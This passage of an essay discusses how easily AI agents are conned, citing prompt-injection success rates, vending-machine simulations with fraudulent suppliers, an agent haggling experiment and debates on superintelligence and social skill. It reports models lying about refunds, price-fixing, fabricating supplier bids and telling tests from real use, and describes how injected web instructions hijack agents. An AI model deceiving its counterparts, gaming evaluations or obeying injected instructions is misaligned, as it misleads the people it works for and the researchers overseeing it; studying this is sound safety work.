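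A model's robustness also depends on the environment it works in. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding environment, but that when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, an attacker allowed 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. VentureBeat also says that other developers don't publish separate results for each environment, which makes it hard to tell whether their models have improved as unevenly.

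### Dishonest suppliers

Andon Labs, which helped run Anthropic's office shop, also runs Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which an agent manages a vending machine business for a simulated year. This is closer to a con than the injection tests are. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent has to negotiate with suppliers, some of whom are adversarial.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership", which could account for much of the difference by itself. It also negotiated prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 got.

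There are at least two explanations for why Claude Opus 4.8 got worse at handling adversaries, and one is a change in its training. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that Anthropic left out training in business skills and robustness against adversarial agents that it had used for Opus 4.7, after finding that this training contributed to dishonesty. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this probably explains the decline.

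The other explanation is that Opus 4.8 may have forgotten what it had learned about its suppliers. On its highest reasoning setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7. More reasoning usually helps a model, but here it filled up the context and forced Opus 4.8 to summarise and discard earlier material more than twice as often as Opus 4.7. When Andon Labs lowered the reasoning setting from "Max" to "High", Opus 4.8 did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7.

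If the training explanation is right, a model's resistance to cheats depends partly on what its developer chooses to teach it, and the lessons that help it resist may also make it more deceptive. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview used deceptive business practices, such as lying about having paid refunds. Opus 4.8 did none of this apart from some price-fixing, and it was the one that suppliers cheated. People who know how to cheat may be good at recognising cheats, and perhaps the same is true of models. But several things changed between these models at once, so this is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

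TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids during a simulated year and finished with a record average balance of $11,182. A high balance doesn't prove that the model resisted fraud, since an agent can lose money to a dishonest supplier and make up for it with good pricing.

### Strong agents against weak ones

A con artist can use an AI model too. If the con artist's model improves as fast as the restaurant's, the restaurant may be no safer than before, so it matters how an agent does against a stronger opponent.

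Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives a rough idea of whether more capable models are harder to con. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then haggled over their belongings on Slack without human help. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

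Opus agents closed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. For the same item, they got $2.68 more when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the average price was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05, on a scale where 4 is perfectly fair. Anthropic showed participants their results from all four markets, and of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them.

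None of this was a con, since Anthropic didn't make the market adversarial, the participants were colleagues, and a buyer can overpay for a bike without believing anything false. Still, it is reasonable to expect that an agent that loses at friendly haggling will also do badly against an opponent that lies. If a person can't tell that an agent got a poor price even when they can see the alternatives, a restaurant may take a long time to notice that its agent has been paying fraudulent refunds.

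### Does intelligence include social skill?

The measurements describe current models. Some people who hold the common view make the bolder claim that even an AI far beyond human ability in science would remain socially naive. They argue that human social skill is a specialised adaptation, which evolved because our ancestors' survival depended on how they dealt with one another. On this view, a machine could become brilliant at chemistry without any such adaptation.

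Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book warning about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at practically all mental work. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, on the book's website, they reply to the objection that charismatic people run the world while clever ones don't. They point out that charisma comes from the brain, just as engineering skill does. They use "intelligence" to mean whatever separates humans from mice, which includes both.

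Their argument can be set out in three steps:

1. Social skill is something the brain does, like mathematics or engineering.
2. A superintelligence would be better than people at practically everything the brain does.
3. So it would be better than people at social skill, including working out when someone is lying.

The first step is hard to dispute. The second follows from the definition of superintelligence, which makes the argument valid but limits what it can prove. If a machine designed new medicines and believed every stranger it met, Yudkowsky and Soares could say that it wasn't yet superintelligent, but people could still build it.

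If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t we be able to exploit the AI’s critical weakness?* also calls it "Hollywood logic" to expect that a machine's strengths must come with a matching weakness. *Won’t machines be fundamentally uncreative, or otherwise fatally flawed?* describes imaginary dodos who make films. In their films, the humans who invade Mauritius have guns but freeze with existential angst at the last moment, and the dodos peck them to death. The real humans had no such weakness, and the dodos died out.

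This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that nature or fairness guarantees AI a fatal flaw, but it doesn't show that an AI will have no flaws. Humans wiped out the dodo despite being prone to optical illusions, superstition and bad investments. The reply also has little bearing on Opus 4.8, which is not a superintelligence and had a weakness that crooked suppliers could exploit.

The argument from evolution fits a machine that engineers programmed by hand for one purpose much better than it fits a language model, which learns from an enormous amount of writing by and about people. Models have learned enough from this writing to out-persuade champion debaters, although nobody designed them with social instincts. Evolution also didn't make people good at spotting a stranger's lies. In experiments they are right only slightly more often than chance, so a machine could match them at that without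 any special adaptation.

A text-trained model may lack experience of being cheated and facing the consequences, but developers can provide at least some of that experience by training it against opponents who lie.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the assumption that minds can be ranked on one scale from less to more intelligent. That assumption makes this debate seem simpler than it is. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. There are countless possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, so any single score for general intelligence is partly arbitrary.

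Human abilities follow a familiar pattern, so someone who can prove theorems can normally also count the chairs in a room. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make, sometimes within the same field.

Their main example is image recognition. Researchers can change a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that identified the original correctly gets the altered one wrong. Critics took these errors as proof that such programs understand nothing, but Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that the programs respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which we don't treat as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

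Prompt injection looks rather similar. A person can easily see that an instruction on a web page to send out a password is not an order from their boss. A model that obeys it has made a bizarre mistake, but this doesn't show that the model is bad at reasoning or even at understanding people. Likewise, a model's gold medal in mathematics is little evidence of how it will respond to a caller who tries to manipulate it with a sad story.

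This account fits the models of 2026 better than a single scale does. Opus 4.8 was better than Opus 4.7 at nearly everything but worse at dealing with dishonest people, and Mythos 5 was far easier to hijack in a browser than a smaller model. Skill and vigilance were also only weakly linked in the experiments with malicious advisers.

But the idea of strange intelligence implies only that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at things people find obvious, not that gullibility will be one of those failures. Developers can also work on a particular failure once they know about it. The drop from 31.5% to 3.7% in the browser test shows how fast they can reduce one, so today's gullibility is weak evidence of a permanent limit.

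Chilson and Schwitzgebel disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about where AI is heading. They think a system with some superhuman abilities and some lasting deficits is much more likely than one that beats us at almost everything. No experiment on present models can settle that. The disagreement hardly matters to the restaurant, which has to choose among the agents on sale this year.

### Is gullibility reassuring?

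Some people find the idea of gullible AI comforting because they think somebody could talk a powerful system into giving up if it ever turned against us.

Criminals have the most reason to look for such a weakness now, and they may find it first. Anthropic points out that a single malicious instruction on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a target. Whoever fools an agent can use its abilities and access, and can therefore do more harm with a more capable one.

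A manipulation that rarely works is also much more useful to a thief than to a rescuer, because the thief can try it on many agents. On the Indirect Prompt Injection test, a single attempt worked against Opus 5 about 0.2% of the time. At that rate, a thief who tried an average attack from the test on 10,000 agents could expect to fool about 20, while someone who had one chance to stop a dangerous agent would fail about 99.8% of the time.

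Developers also have strong commercial reasons to remove the weakness, because few businesses want an agent that strangers can trick into handing over money. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that what excited him most about Opus 5, more than its other test scores, was that it was the company's "least prompt injectable model yet". Robustness isn't Anthropic's only priority, since it accepted a less robust model when it dropped the training that had encouraged dishonesty. Still, anyone who wants to exploit a weakness in a future system has to hope that its makers will overlook it or decide to leave it in.

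Safety researchers depend on one kind of gullibility. They put models in invented situations, such as a fake company with a tempting secret, to see how they behave, and the results mean much less if a model realises it is being tested. This kind of gullibility seems to be shrinking, even in Opus 4.8, the model that sent its money to fraudulent wholesalers. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that Opus 4.8 could tell real usage data from artificial copies 79% of the time, up from 68% for Opus 4.7.
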